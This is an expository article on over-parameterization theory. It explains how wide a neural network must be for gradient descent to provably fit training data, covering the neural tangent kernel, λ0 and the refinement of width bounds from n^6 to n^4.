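# How wide a neural network must be for gradient descent to provably reach low training loss

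## What does it mean to prove that gradient descent trains a network?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable coefficients, called weights. Training means changing the weights until the network's outputs on a set of examples come close to the known answers. The total error on those examples is the training loss. The usual way to lower it is gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. In practice this often brings the loss of a large network almost to zero. Since 2018 researchers have partly explained this success by proving that gradient descent from random starting weights reaches low training loss if the layers contain enough neurons. Estimates of how many neurons are enough differ enormously, and much of the difference comes from what each author set out to prove. These results don't cover new data, on which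 a network can predict badly even if it fits every training example.

### The network, the loss and the starting point

The simplest case has two layers of weights. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, wrote it as

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^{m} a_r\,\sigma(w_r\cdot x).$$

The input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers. Each of the $m$ hidden neurons takes the inner product of $x$ with its own weight vector $w_r$ and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$, the activation. The output adds up the results with weights $a_r$. The number $m$ is the width. The most common activation is ReLU, $\sigma(z)=\max(0,z)$, which has a kink at zero; tanh is a smooth alternative. An $L$-layer network repeats the hidden step, with a weight matrix $W_l$ for each layer:

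$$h_0=x,\qquad h_l=\sigma(W_l h_{l-1})\ \text{ for } l=1,\dots,L-1,\qquad f(x)=W_L h_{L-1}.$$

The depth $L$ counts layers of weights, so a two-layer network has one hidden layer.

Given $n$ training examples $(x_i,y_i)$, the squared loss is $\mathcal L=\frac12\sum_i (f(x_i)-y_i)^2$. For classification into two classes, with labels $y_i=\pm1$, a common choice is the logistic loss $\sum_i\log(1+e^{-y_i f(x_i)})$. The squared loss can be exactly zero, but the logistic loss is always positive and only tends to zero as the outputs grow without limit. Once the logistic loss drops below $\log 2$, the network classifies every training example correctly.

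Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ updates the vector $\theta$ of all the weights by the rule $\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\eta\nabla\mathcal L(\theta_k)$. As $\eta$ goes to zero, this becomes gradient flow, $d\theta/dt=-\nabla\mathcal L(\theta)$. Many proofs start with gradient flow because the calculus is simpler, then bound the error that finite steps add.

The starting weights are random, usually independent Gaussians. Under standard initialization, such as LeCun's or He's scheme, their variance is a constant divided by the number of inputs to the layer, which keeps signals about the same size from layer to layer. Du and colleagues instead use weights of order one and put the factor $1/\sqrt m$ in front. Both conventions can give the same output scale $\kappa$, the typical size of the output at initialization, but the gradients differ, so a width condition proved under one does not automatically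 carry over to the other.

### Why success is not obvious

The smallest example is a network with one neuron and no activation, trained on a single input $x=1$ with label $1$. Its output is $aw$ and its loss is $\frac12(aw-1)^2$. The weights $(a,w)=(1,1)$ and $(2,\frac12)$ both fit perfectly, but their midpoint $(1.5,0.75)$ outputs $1.125$, so its loss is positive. The loss is therefore not convex, because any point between two minima of a convex function is also a minimum. This means the standard guarantees for gradient descent on convex functions do not apply.

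*Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) showed that when a network has more weights than examples, the perfect fits generally form a curved surface, like the hyperbola $aw=1$. The loss is then not convex in any neighbourhood of a perfect fit, however small, so a proof cannot rely on convexity even for the last stretch of training.

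The gradient of the toy loss vanishes at $a=w=0$, where the loss is $\frac12$, so gradient descent started there never moves. Gradient flow from any start with $a=-w$ converges to the same point. A random Gaussian start has probability zero of lying on that line, which illustrates why the theorems are stated for random starts rather than for all starts.

*The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) proves that, for general data, minimizing the squared error is NP-hard even for a single ReLU neuron. On the usual assumption that P differs from NP, no efficient method therefore works on every data set. According to *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (2018), training a network with two hidden layers is also NP-hard. With enough neurons in the first hidden layer, however, a purpose-built algorithm, rather than gradient descent, finds an exact fit in polynomial time.

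*A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) points out that networks with far more parameters than examples have weights that give zero training error, as long as the data are not degenerate. The puzzle is why gradient descent finds such weights. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2016 that it does so even when the labels are random, so the explanation cannot depend on the labels following a sensible pattern.

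### The typical theorem

Most results in this field show that if the width exceeds a certain function of $n$, $L$ and the data, then gradient descent with a small enough step size brings the loss below $\varepsilon$ within a certain number of steps, with high probability over the starting weights.

In the version by Allen-Zhu and colleagues, the width must exceed a polynomial in $n$, $L$ and $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the smallest distance between two training inputs. The number of steps is another such polynomial times $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so each further tenfold cut in the loss takes the same number of steps. Optimization researchers call this linear convergence, although the loss falls exponentially.

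It matters that the width does not depend on $\varepsilon$. Du and colleagues point out that an earlier theorem, by Li and Liang, required more neurons for greater accuracy, so it could not show that the training loss of any one finite network converges to zero.

Authors usually state the width condition with the symbol $\Omega$. The condition $m=\Omega(n^2)$ means that $m$ must be at least some constant times $n^2$. A tilde, as in $\tilde\Omega(n^2)$, means that the bound also omits logarithmic factors.

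### The tangent kernel and the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality

Nearly all of the proofs track the network's predictions instead of its weights. *Global convergence of Gradient Descent* (Du and Rangarajan, 2022) explains that this is because many settings of the weights reach zero loss, but they all produce the same predictions, which equal the labels.

Let $r$ be the vector of errors $f(x_i)-y_i$, and let $J$ be the matrix whose $i$-th row is the gradient of $f(x_i)$ with respect to all trained weights. The tangent kernel matrix is $K=JJ^{\top}$, also called the neural tangent kernel (NTK) or Gram matrix. It is $n$ by $n$, and its entry $K_{ij}$ measures how strongly a training step on example $j$ also moves the prediction on example $i$. For the squared loss the chain rule gives $\nabla\mathcal L=J^{\top}r$, and therefore

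$$\|\nabla\mathcal L\|^2=r^{\top}JJ^{\top}r=r^{\top}Kr$$
$$\ge\lambda_{\min}(K)\,\|r\|^2=2\lambda_{\min}(K)\,\mathcal L,$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(K)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $K$. As long as that eigenvalue is positive, the gradient cannot vanish while any loss remains. In the toy example $K$ is the single number $a^2+w^2$, which is zero only at the trap.

A loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality if $\|\nabla\mathcal L\|^2\ge 2\mu\mathcal L$ for some fixed $\mu>0$. (Some authors drop the 2.) Along gradient flow, the loss then changes at the rate $-\|\nabla\mathcal L\|^2\le -2\mu\mathcal L$, so $\mathcal L(t)\le e^{-2\mu t}\mathcal L(0)$. This argument does not require convexity.

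Nguyen (2021) remarks in *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU* that the kernel bound is not yet a PL inequality, because $\lambda_{\min}(K)$ changes with the weights. One has to show that it starts out positive and stays bounded away from zero along the whole path. Liu and colleagues proved that the inequality need only hold within a ball of radius of order $1/\mu$ around the starting weights. The ball then contains a perfect fit, and gradient descent converges to one. Having some extra neurons does not by itself guarantee that the inequality holds. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape of Shallow ReLU* (2020) describes a setting in which it fails arbitrarily close to a global minimum.

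Proofs usually establish that the eigenvalue stays positive by showing that the weights hardly move, so the network behaves like its linear approximation at initialization. This is called the near-initialization regime, or lazy training. A large output scale $\kappa$ puts a network in this regime.

At random initialization $K$ is random, but for a very wide network with suitable scaling it is close to a fixed limiting matrix, whose smallest eigenvalue is $\lambda_0$. For the two-layer ReLU network above, with inputs of length one and only the first layer trained, the limiting entry for two inputs at angle $\phi$ is $\cos\phi\,(\pi-\phi)/2\pi$. With just two training inputs, $\lambda_0$ is $0.5$ when they are at right angles, about $0.035$ at ten degrees and about $0.003$ at one degree. Nearly identical inputs are hard to tell apart when their labels differ, and $\lambda_0$ measures that difficulty.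 Du and colleagues proved that $\lambda_0$ is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel. Since width conditions usually contain a power of $1/\lambda_0$, a few near-duplicates in the data can raise the required width a lot.

### What changes from one theorem to the next

Two theorems with the same exponent may differ in most other ways. Nguyen trains every layer. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) writes out a two-layer theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of the proof. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) adds random noise to gradient flow and lets the weights move far from their initial values. All five theorems below cover the squared loss.

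| Theorem | Weights trained | Activation | Starting weights | Condition on inputs | Loss reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | first of two layers | ReLU | Gaussian, with random ±1 output weights | no two parallel | zero |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | hidden layers, any depth | ReLU | Gaussian | every pair at least δ apart | zero |
| Nguyen | all layers, any depth | ReLU | LeCun's scheme, with smaller output weights if deep | random, from a well-behaved distribution | zero |
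| Zhu | both layers, biases fixed | smooth and bounded | paired neurons that cancel, so the output starts at zero | λ₀ positive | zero |
| Tsipory and colleagues | all layers, fixed depth | smooth and bounded | Gaussian | a first-layer analogue of λ₀ positive | a positive floor |

The choice of which layers to train can change the nature of the problem. Training only the output layer makes the squared loss convex, so convergence is no longer hard to explain, which is why Allen-Zhu and colleagues left that layer fixed. The starting weights can change the exponent in the required width. Under Nguyen's general theorem, a last hidden layer of width $n$ is enough for certain specially chosen starting weights, while LeCun's initialization needs width of order $n^2$ for two-layer networks, and a variant of it needs about $n^3$ for deeper ones.

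The logistic loss, unlike the squared loss, gives the network no finite target to fit. Tsipory and colleagues note that cross-entropy, its general form, reaches its minimum only as the weights grow to infinity, so without a penalty on large weights the kernel drifts from its initial value. Some theorems for classification replace $\lambda_0$ with a margin $\gamma$, which measures how clearly the tangent-kernel features at initialization separate the two classes.

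The meaning of "converges" also varies between results. The noise in the method of Tsipory and colleagues keeps the expected loss above a positive floor, though more width and less noise together can lower that floor below any chosen target. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures Beyond the NTK* (2026) guarantees that training arrives near a stationary point, where the gradient vanishes. This does not guarantee low loss, since the trap in the toy example is also a stationary point.

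### Two traps in reading a width condition

Some authors count neurons and others count parameters (individual weights). A two-layer network of width $m$ has $m(d+1)$ parameters, and each set of weights connecting two hidden layers of width $m$ adds $m^2$. A deep network can therefore have $n$ parameters with only about $\sqrt n$ neurons, as *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* (Bombari, Amani and Mondelli, 2023) stresses.

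"Linear in $n$" could describe either the parameter count or the width, and the difference is large in practice. The cited example is CIFAR-10, a collection with 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, where roughly a million parameters are enough to fit random labels. A two-layer network has a million parameters at a width of about 325, but over 150 million at a width of 50,000.

The notation is inconsistent. Liu and colleagues use $m$ for the number of parameters in their general theory and for the width in their treatment of networks. Zhu uses $m$ for the number of examples. Tsipory and colleagues use $L$ for the number of hidden layers, which is one fewer than the number of weight layers.

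The kernel argument needs at least $n$ parameters, because the rank of $K$ cannot exceed the number of parameters. With fewer than $n$, $\lambda_{\min}(K)$ is zero for all parameter values, and the proof requires it to be positive.

The widths in these theorems are sufficient but not shown to be necessary. If a theorem requires width $n^4$, gradient descent may still work just as well at width $n$. Du and colleagues said they had used only the simplest probability inequalities and expected their bound to improve. Allen-Zhu and colleagues did not try to optimize their polynomials, and they attribute most of the size to a worst-case treatment of the kink in ReLU. The survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) compares the first explicit bound, of order $n^6$, with networks used for ImageNet. For a million images, $n^6$ is $10^{36}$, while the widths used in practice barely exceed $10^4$.

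Zhu's theorem is the clearest example because every constant in it is explicit. For 16 random training examples with 8 coordinates each, it requires between $2.5\times10^{15}$ and $5.4\times10^{15}$ neurons, although two neurons already have more trainable weights than there are examples. A computer has checked the theorem, but it proves only that this width is sufficient, not that 16 examples need it. Getting the kernel close to its limit at the start accounts for only about $2\times10^8$ of those neurons. The rest come from the step that keeps the kernel from drifting during training. A smaller exponent in a later paper may therefore reflect a better bound on that drift, with no change in how the network trains. Showing that some width is necessary requires a different argument, which proves that narrower networks fail.

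## Why does a very wide network train to zero loss?

A network's output is the sum of contributions from all its neurons, so in a very wide network each neuron's weights have to change only a little for the output to reach the label. Changes that small leave the tangent kernel matrix almost unchanged, so its smallest eigenvalue stays positive and gradient descent drives the loss to zero. Du and colleagues proved this for two-layer ReLU networks with an explicit width of order $n^6$.

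They fix the output weights at random signs, $a_r=\pm1$, and train only the hidden weights $w_r$, which start as independent standard Gaussians. The inputs have length one, and the labels stay below some constant in size. Let $u(t)$ be the vector of the $n$ predictions at time $t$, and $y$ the vector of labels. Let $\delta$ be the accepted probability of an unlucky random start (Allen-Zhu and colleagues use the same letter for the distance between inputs). The theorem for gradient flow is that if $\lambda_0>0$ and

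$$m\ \ge\ C\,\frac{n^6}{\lambda_0^4\,\delta^3}$$

for a certain constant $C$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\|y-u(t)\|^2\le e^{-\lambda_0 t}\,\|y-u(0)\|^2\quad\text{for all } t.$$

### The equation for the predictions

By the chain rule, the predictions under gradient flow obey

$$\frac{du}{dt}=H(t)\,(y-u),$$

where $H(t)$ is the tangent kernel matrix of the first layer. For ReLU it has a simple form. Call a neuron active on an input $x$ if $w_r\cdot x\ge 0$. The gradient of $f(x_i)$ with respect to $w_r$ is $a_r x_i/\sqrt m$ if the neuron is active on $x_i$, and zero otherwise. Taking inner products and adding over the neurons gives

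$$H_{ij}(t)=(x_i\cdot x_j)\times(\text{fraction of neurons active on both } x_i \text{ and } x_j).$$

The weights affect $H$ only through which neurons are active on which inputs. If that pattern never changed, $H$ would be constant and the equation would be linear, so the part of the error along each eigenvector of $H$ would shrink exponentially, at a rate equal to the corresponding eigenvalue. Some neurons do switch on or off during training, but the rest of the proof shows that few do.

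### The kernel at the start

At initialization, each entry $H_{ij}(0)$ is an average over $m$ independent random neurons. As $m$ grows, this average approaches a limit $H^\infty_{ij}$, which is $x_i\cdot x_j$ times the probability that a neuron with random Gaussian weights is active on both inputs. The smallest eigenvalue of $H^\infty$ is $\lambda_0$.

Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its mean. Applied to all $n^2$ entries at once, it shows that with high probability every entry is within $4\sqrt{\log(n/\delta)/m}$ of its limit. The matrix $H(0)-H^\infty$ can then stretch a vector by at most $n$ times that amount, and no eigenvalue can differ by more than this. Keeping the difference below $\lambda_0/4$ takes

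$$m=\Omega\!\left(\frac{n^2}{\lambda_0^2}\log\frac n\delta\right),$$

after which the smallest eigenvalue of $H(0)$ is at least $\tfrac34\lambda_0$. For $n=1000$ and $\lambda_0=\tfrac14$, the ratio $n^2/\lambda_0^2$ is 16 million. That is already a lot of neurons, but the later steps of the proof demand far more.

### Small movements switch few neurons

Suppose no weight vector has moved further than $R$ from its starting point. Since the inputs have length one, $w_r\cdot x_i$ has changed by at most $R$. Neuron $r$ can have switched on or off for $x_i$ only if $w_r(0)\cdot x_i$ was within $R$ of zero. That quantity is a standard Gaussian, so the probability of this is at most $2R/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.8R$. So for small $R$, the jump in ReLU's gradient at zero affects hardly any neurons on $x_i$.

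The entry $H_{ij}$ changes only through neurons that have switched on $x_i$ or on $x_j$, so its expected change is at most $4R/\sqrt{2\pi}$. Summing over the whole matrix gives $4n^2R/\sqrt{2\pi}$. Du and colleagues then apply Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative random quantity exceeds $1/\delta$ times its average with probability at most $\delta$. With probability $1-\delta$, the total change is therefore at most $4n^2R/(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\delta)$. To keep this below $\lambda_0/4$ they need

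$$R=\frac{\sqrt{2\pi}}{16}\cdot\frac{\delta\lambda_0}{n^2}\approx 0.16\,\frac{\delta\lambda_0}{n^2},$$

and the smallest eigenvalue of $H$ is then at least $\lambda_0/2$. The bound holds for every choice of weights within $R$ of the start, so the proof does not have to follow the path that training takes inside that region.

The region is tiny compared with the initial weights. With $n=1000$, $\lambda_0=\tfrac14$ and $\delta=0.1$, each weight vector may move by about $4\times10^{-9}$, while its starting length in 1000 dimensions is about 32.

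### Fast convergence keeps the movements small

Now suppose instead that the smallest eigenvalue of $H$ has stayed at or above $\lambda_0/2$ so far. The PL inequality then holds with $\mu=\lambda_0/2$, so the error $\|y-u(s)\|$ shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda_0 s/2}$. The speed of a single neuron is at most

$$\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^n|y_i-u_i(s)|\le\sqrt{\frac nm}\;\|y-u(s)\|.$$

Integrating over all time bounds the distance that any neuron can travel by

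$$R'=\frac{2\sqrt n\,\|y-u(0)\|}{\sqrt m\,\lambda_0}.$$

(The paper has $e^{-\lambda_0 s}$ in place of $e^{-\lambda_0 s/2}$ at this point and so loses the factor 2, which does not affect the exponents.)

At initialization the predictions are of order one, like the labels, so $\|y-u(0)\|^2$ is of order $n$ on average. Markov's inequality again shows that it is at most of order $n/\delta$ with probability $1-\delta$, so $R'$ is of order $n/(\lambda_0\sqrt{m\delta})$.

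The exponential decay matters because it makes the integral finite. In their lecture notes, Du and Rangarajan first bound the distance with the errors held constant and get order $t/\sqrt m$. That bound grows with training time, so any fixed width would cover only a limited period of training. When the errors decay exponentially, a single width is enough no matter how long training runs.

The network can learn even though its neurons barely move. Each of the $m$ neurons moves by about $1/\sqrt m$ and enters the output with a factor $1/\sqrt m$, so its movement changes the output by about $1/m$. If these changes have the same sign, they add up to a change of order one.

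### Combining the two bounds

The last two steps depend on each other, since the eigenvalue stays large if the neurons move little, and vice versa. The proof avoids circularity by considering the first time some neuron reaches distance $R$. Until then the eigenvalue is at least $\lambda_0/2$, so no neuron has moved further than $R'$. If $R'<R$, no neuron can ever reach distance $R$, so both bounds hold throughout training.

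All that remains is to choose $m$ so that $R'<R$. Leaving out constants, this means

$$\frac{n}{\lambda_0\sqrt{m\delta}}<\frac{\delta\lambda_0}{n^2},\qquad\text{or}\qquad \sqrt m>\frac{n^3}{\lambda_0^2\,\delta^{3/2}},$$

and squaring gives the condition in the theorem. Each factor has an identifiable origin:

| Where the factor comes from | Factor in √m | Factor in m |
|---|---|---|
| adding up the changes in all n² kernel entries | n² | n⁴ |
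| each neuron's gradient is a sum over n examples | √n | n |
| the initial error is a sum over n examples | √n | n |
| the kernel may change by only a fraction of λ₀ | 1/λ₀ | 1/λ₀² |
| the error takes a time of about 1/λ₀ to decay | 1/λ₀ | 1/λ₀² |
| Markov's inequality for the change in the kernel | 1/δ | 1/δ² |
| Markov's inequality for the initial error | 1/√δ | 1/δ |

Four of the six powers of $n$ come from one crude step, which adds up the sizes of the changes in all $n^2$ matrix entries as if they all acted on the same direction at full strength. If one could hold every entry near its expected change at the same time, the matrix of changes would stretch a vector by at most $n$ times the expected change instead of $n^2$ times. $R$ could then be $n$ times larger, and the exponent of $n$ would drop from 6 to 4. Using Markov's inequality also increases the required width, which grows by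 a factor of 1000 when the accepted failure probability is lowered from 10% to 1%.

The same width works for gradient descent with a step size $\eta$ of order $\lambda_0/n^2$. Each step then multiplies the squared error by at most $1-\eta\lambda_0/2$, so reaching a loss of $\varepsilon$ takes at most $(n^2/\lambda_0^2)\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps, up to constants and the size of the initial loss. The step size must be this small because a finite step adds an overshoot of up to $\eta^2n^2\|y-u\|^2$, which must stay below the progress of about $\eta\lambda_0\|y-u\|^2$. If gradient flow also trains the output weights, the equation for the predictions gains a second kernel matrix. That matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so it cannot slow convergence, and the width condition grows only by a logarithmic factor.

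### Two earlier results from 2018

The observation that few neurons switch in a wide network comes from Li and Liang (2018), in *Learning Overparameterized Neural Networks via Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Data*. They trained only the hidden layer of a two-layer ReLU classifier, using cross-entropy loss and data in which each class consists of a few tight, well-separated clusters. Their proof compares the true gradient with a "pseudo gradient", computed as if every neuron kept its initial on/off pattern. The two agree for most neurons early in training, and the pseudo gradient is large unless the error is already small.

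The width in their theorem grows with $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the accepted error rate on new examples. Their simplified case, with one point per cluster, shows why. While the error is above $\varepsilon$, their argument guarantees only that a constant share of the neurons have gradients of order $\varepsilon$. A step of size $\eta$ then lowers the loss by about $\eta m\varepsilon^2$, so training may take $1/(\eta m\varepsilon^2)$ steps, in which a neuron can travel a distance of $1/(m\varepsilon^2)$. Under their initialization, the frozen pattern remains accurate enough only up to a distance of about $\varepsilon/\sqrt m$. Keeping the first distance below the second requires $m$ of order $1/\varepsilon^6$, apart from logarithms. Du and colleagues avoid this requirement because the errors in their analysis decay exponentially, so the total distance travelled does not depend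 on the target accuracy.

Li and Liang also note that each training example can be its own cluster. A network can then fit arbitrary labels with a width polynomial in the number of examples and in the inverse of the smallest distance between any two of them.

Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced the kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (the 2018 paper, not the 2022 survey with the same main title). They proved that as the widths of all hidden layers go to infinity, the kernel at initialization converges to a fixed limit and, for smooth activations, stays there throughout any finite period of training. They noted that the change in each neuron vanishes in the limit, although the collective change does not. Their result covers any depth, but it does not give a sufficient number of neurons for a given data set. Du and colleagues gave such a number for two-layer networks and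 extended the argument to ReLU and to unlimited training time.

### What near-duplicate inputs do to the bound

How large $n^6/\lambda_0^4$ really is depends on the data, through $\lambda_0$. The earlier example of two inputs of length one, at an angle $\theta$, shows how strongly. The weight vectors that are active on one input fill half of space, and the two half-spaces overlap in a wedge of angle $\pi-\theta$. A random neuron is therefore active on both inputs with probability $(\pi-\theta)/2\pi$, and

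$$H^\infty=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&k\\k&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},\qquad k=\cos\theta\,\frac{\pi-\theta}{2\pi}.$$

The eigenvalues are $\tfrac12+k$ and $\tfrac12-k$. For angles up to 90 degrees $k$ is not negative, so

$$\lambda_0=\frac12-\cos\theta\,\frac{\pi-\theta}{2\pi}.$$

| Angle between the inputs | λ₀ | 1/λ₀⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.5 | 16 |
| 60° | 0.333 | 81 |
| 10° | 0.035 | 670,000 |
| 1° | 0.0029 | 15 billion |

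At 60 degrees, $k$ is $\tfrac12\times\tfrac13=\tfrac16$, so $\lambda_0=\tfrac13$. For small angles, $\lambda_0$ is close to $\theta/2\pi$, so halving the angle multiplies the required width by about 16. Moving the inputs from 60 degrees apart to 1 degree apart multiplies the required width by nearly 200 million, although there are still only two examples.

The eigenvector for the small eigenvalue is $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, the direction in which one prediction rises while the other falls. When the two inputs are 1 degree apart, the other eigenvalue is about 0.997. If the kernel stays at its limit, the error the two examples share decays about 350 times as fast as the difference between their errors. Gradient descent therefore fits two near-duplicates much faster when they have the same label than when they have opposite labels.

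Marreddy and Liu (2026), in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, argue that real data sets mostly resemble the quick case. They assume that the difference between two labels is at most a constant times the distance between the inputs. For two inputs at a small angle $\theta$ and an infinitely wide network of any depth, the squared component of the labels along the slow direction is then only of order $\theta^2$. When they trained a five-layer convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the loss dropped quickly while the bound based on the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_0$ stayed nearly flat. A tiny $\lambda_0$ can make the guarantee almost useless without making training slow. A theorem for arbitrary labels cannot make their assumption, because it also has to cover near-duplicates with opposite labels.

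### When λ₀ is positive

Du and colleagues prove that $\lambda_0>0$ when no two inputs are parallel. They treat the gradient feature of an input $x_i$ as a function of a random weight vector $w$, equal to $x_i$ where $w\cdot x_i\ge0$ and zero elsewhere. This function jumps by $x_i$ across the hyperplane $w\cdot x_i=0$. Because no other input is parallel to $x_i$, some point on that hyperplane lies on none of the other inputs' hyperplanes. The other features are continuous at that point, so no linear combination of them can cancel the jump. The features are therefore linearly independent, so $H^\infty$ has no zero eigenvalue.

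Some condition of this kind is necessary, because no function can fit two identical inputs with different labels. Identical inputs give $H^\infty$ two identical rows, so $\lambda_0=0$.

"Parallel" also covers opposite directions, because several opposite pairs together can make $\lambda_0$ zero. A single pair does not, since $k$ is then zero and both eigenvalues are $\tfrac12$. But the features of $x$ and $-x$ differ by the constant vector $x$, so if the data contain three directions in one plane together with their opposites, the three constant vectors are linearly dependent and $\lambda_0$ is zero.

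### How λ₀ changes with the number of examples

The diagonal entries of $H^\infty$ are all $\tfrac12$, so the average eigenvalue is $\tfrac12$ and $\lambda_0$ cannot be larger. Random inputs in high dimension come close to this limit. The entry for two inputs with inner product $\rho$ is

$$\frac{\rho}{4}+\frac{\rho\,\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}.$$

Two random directions in $d$ dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with $\rho$ of order $1/\sqrt d$, so the second term is of order $1/d$ off the diagonal. On the diagonal, where $\rho=1$, it is $\tfrac14$. The matrix is therefore roughly a quarter of the matrix of inner products plus a quarter of the identity, and the identity term keeps $\lambda_0$ near or above $\tfrac14$.

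Montanari and Zhong made this rigorous for uniformly random inputs in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2020). When $n$ is well below $d^2$, the multiple of the identity is the variance of the activation's derivative, which is $\tfrac14$ for ReLU. For larger $n$ the multiple is smaller, but it stays bounded away from zero while $n$ grows like a fixed power of $d$. They also showed that for such data the kernel at initialization is already close to its limit once the number of parameters exceeds $n$ by logarithmic factors. The initialization step of Du and colleagues uses $n^2$ neurons, which is far more than such data require.

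*Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Nguyen, Mondelli and Montufar, 2021) extended this result to deep ReLU networks and to a wider class of distributions, including Gaussian data. When the inputs have length of order one, the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel stays above a positive constant, again provided that $n$ grows no faster than a fixed power of $d$.

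If the dimension stays fixed as the number of data points grows, the points crowd together. Among $n$ random points on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions there are about $n^2/2$ pairs, and a given pair lies within a small distance $s$ with probability of order $s^{d-1}$, so the closest pair is about $n^{-2/(d-1)}$ apart. For two points a small distance $s$ apart, the corresponding two-by-two block of $H^\infty$ has a smallest eigenvalue of about $s/(2\pi)$, and the smallest eigenvalue of the whole matrix cannot exceed that of any such block. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) points out that this crowding drives the matrix's smallest eigenvalue towards zero at any fixed depth.

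Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar (2024), in *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data*, proved that for uniformly random points in a fixed dimension $d\ge3$, the smallest eigenvalue lies between $n^{-4/(d-1)}$ and $n^{-2/(d-1)}$, up to logarithmic factors. It stays roughly constant only if $d$ grows at least as fast as $\log n$. Their kernel includes the output layer, but leaving that layer out can only lower the smallest eigenvalue, so the upper bound also applies to $\lambda_0$. For inputs on an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, $\lambda_0$ is then at most about $1/n$, so the condition that appears to require $n^6$ neurons requires at least $n^{10}$.

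Su and Yang (2019), in *On Learning Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, had already criticized Du and colleagues for overlooking how $\lambda_0$ depends on $n$. They proved that for inputs drawn from a fixed distribution, the smallest eigenvalue tends to zero as $n$ grows. But their matrix has an extra factor of $1/n$, so its smallest eigenvalue is at most about $1/(2n)$ for any data, even orthogonal inputs. This makes the theorem weaker evidence for their criticism than it seems. The bounds of Karhadkar and colleagues, which don't have this factor, show that the criticism is correct in a fixed dimension.

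### The experiment

Du and colleagues also trained networks of several widths on synthetic data. They drew $n=1000$ inputs uniformly from the unit sphere in $d=1000$ dimensions and gave each a label from a standard Gaussian, so there was no pattern to learn. They ran gradient descent for 100 epochs with a fixed step size and recorded three quantities during training:

- the training loss
- the share of the $mn$ neuron–input pairs whose on/off state differed from the start
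- the largest distance that any weight vector had moved.

In wider networks the loss fell faster, a smaller share of the pairs switched, and the largest movement was smaller. The proof predicts the last two trends. The data were about as favourable as random data can be, since $\lambda_0$ is close to $\tfrac14$ when $n=d=1000$, but the required width $n^6/\lambda_0^4$ is still about $2.6\times10^{20}$, before counting the constant and the factor $1/\delta^3$. The experiment supports the mechanism, but it cannot test the width condition because no one can train a network that wide.

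The faster convergence of wider networks does not follow from the theorem, whose guaranteed rate depends on $\lambda_0$ and not on $m$. Du and colleagues suggest that $H$ changes less during training in a wider network, so its smallest eigenvalue stays larger. That is plausible, but they did not record the eigenvalue.

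## How wide must a two-layer network be to fit any labels?

The exponent 6 in the theorem of Du and colleagues comes from a few loose inequalities, which several groups replaced with tighter ones from 2019 onwards. For ReLU, the required number of neurons fell to about $n^4$ and then $n^2$. For smooth activations and well-spread inputs, it fell to about $n^2/d$ and then $n^{3/2}/d$. These theorems all use the squared loss and allow arbitrary labels of bounded size, but they do not all apply to the same network, because some authors also changed the activation, the starting weights or the layers that gradient descent trains.

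### From n⁶ to n⁴ with better probability estimates

Song and Yang (2019), in *Over-parametrization for Learning and Generalization in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, kept the structure of the $n^6$ proof and changed only its probability estimates. Du and colleagues added up the changes in all $n^2$ kernel entries. Song and Yang instead use the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which lowers the bound on the change in the kernel from about $n^2R$ to about $nR$ if no neuron moves further than $R$.

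This requires bounding every entry at once, and Markov's inequality is too weak for that. Song and Yang use the independence of the neurons. The entry $H_{ij}$ can change by at most the fraction of neurons that start within $R$ of switching on or off for input $x_i$ or $x_j$. Bernstein's inequality, which is sharper for sums of independent bounded quantities, shows that this fraction exceeds $3R$ with probability at most $e^{-mR/10}$. For large $m$, this probability is small enough that all $n^2$ entries satisfy the bound together with high probability.

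The permitted movement is now $R=\lambda_0/(64n)$, where the older proof had a multiple of $\delta\lambda_0/n^2$. A neuron still travels a distance of order $n/(\lambda_0\sqrt m)$, up to logarithms, so the proof closes when

$$\frac{n}{\lambda_0\sqrt m}<\frac{\lambda_0}{n},\qquad\text{or}\qquad m>\frac{n^4}{\lambda_0^4},$$

leaving out constants. The dependence on the failure probability $\delta$ drops from $1/\delta^3$ to about $\log^3(n/\delta)$. For $n=1000$, going from a 10% to a 1% chance of failure now roughly doubles the width instead of multiplying it by 1000. With $\lambda_0=\frac14$ the width itself falls from $2.6\times10^{20}$ to $2.6\times10^{14}$, before constants and logarithms.

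### Whether Song and Yang proved n² or n⁴

The same paper is also titled *Quadratic Suffices for Over-parametrization via Matrix Chernoff Bound*, and some later authors cite it for an $n^2$ bound. Its general bound is $n^4$, and the $n^2$ bound requires two further conditions on the data.

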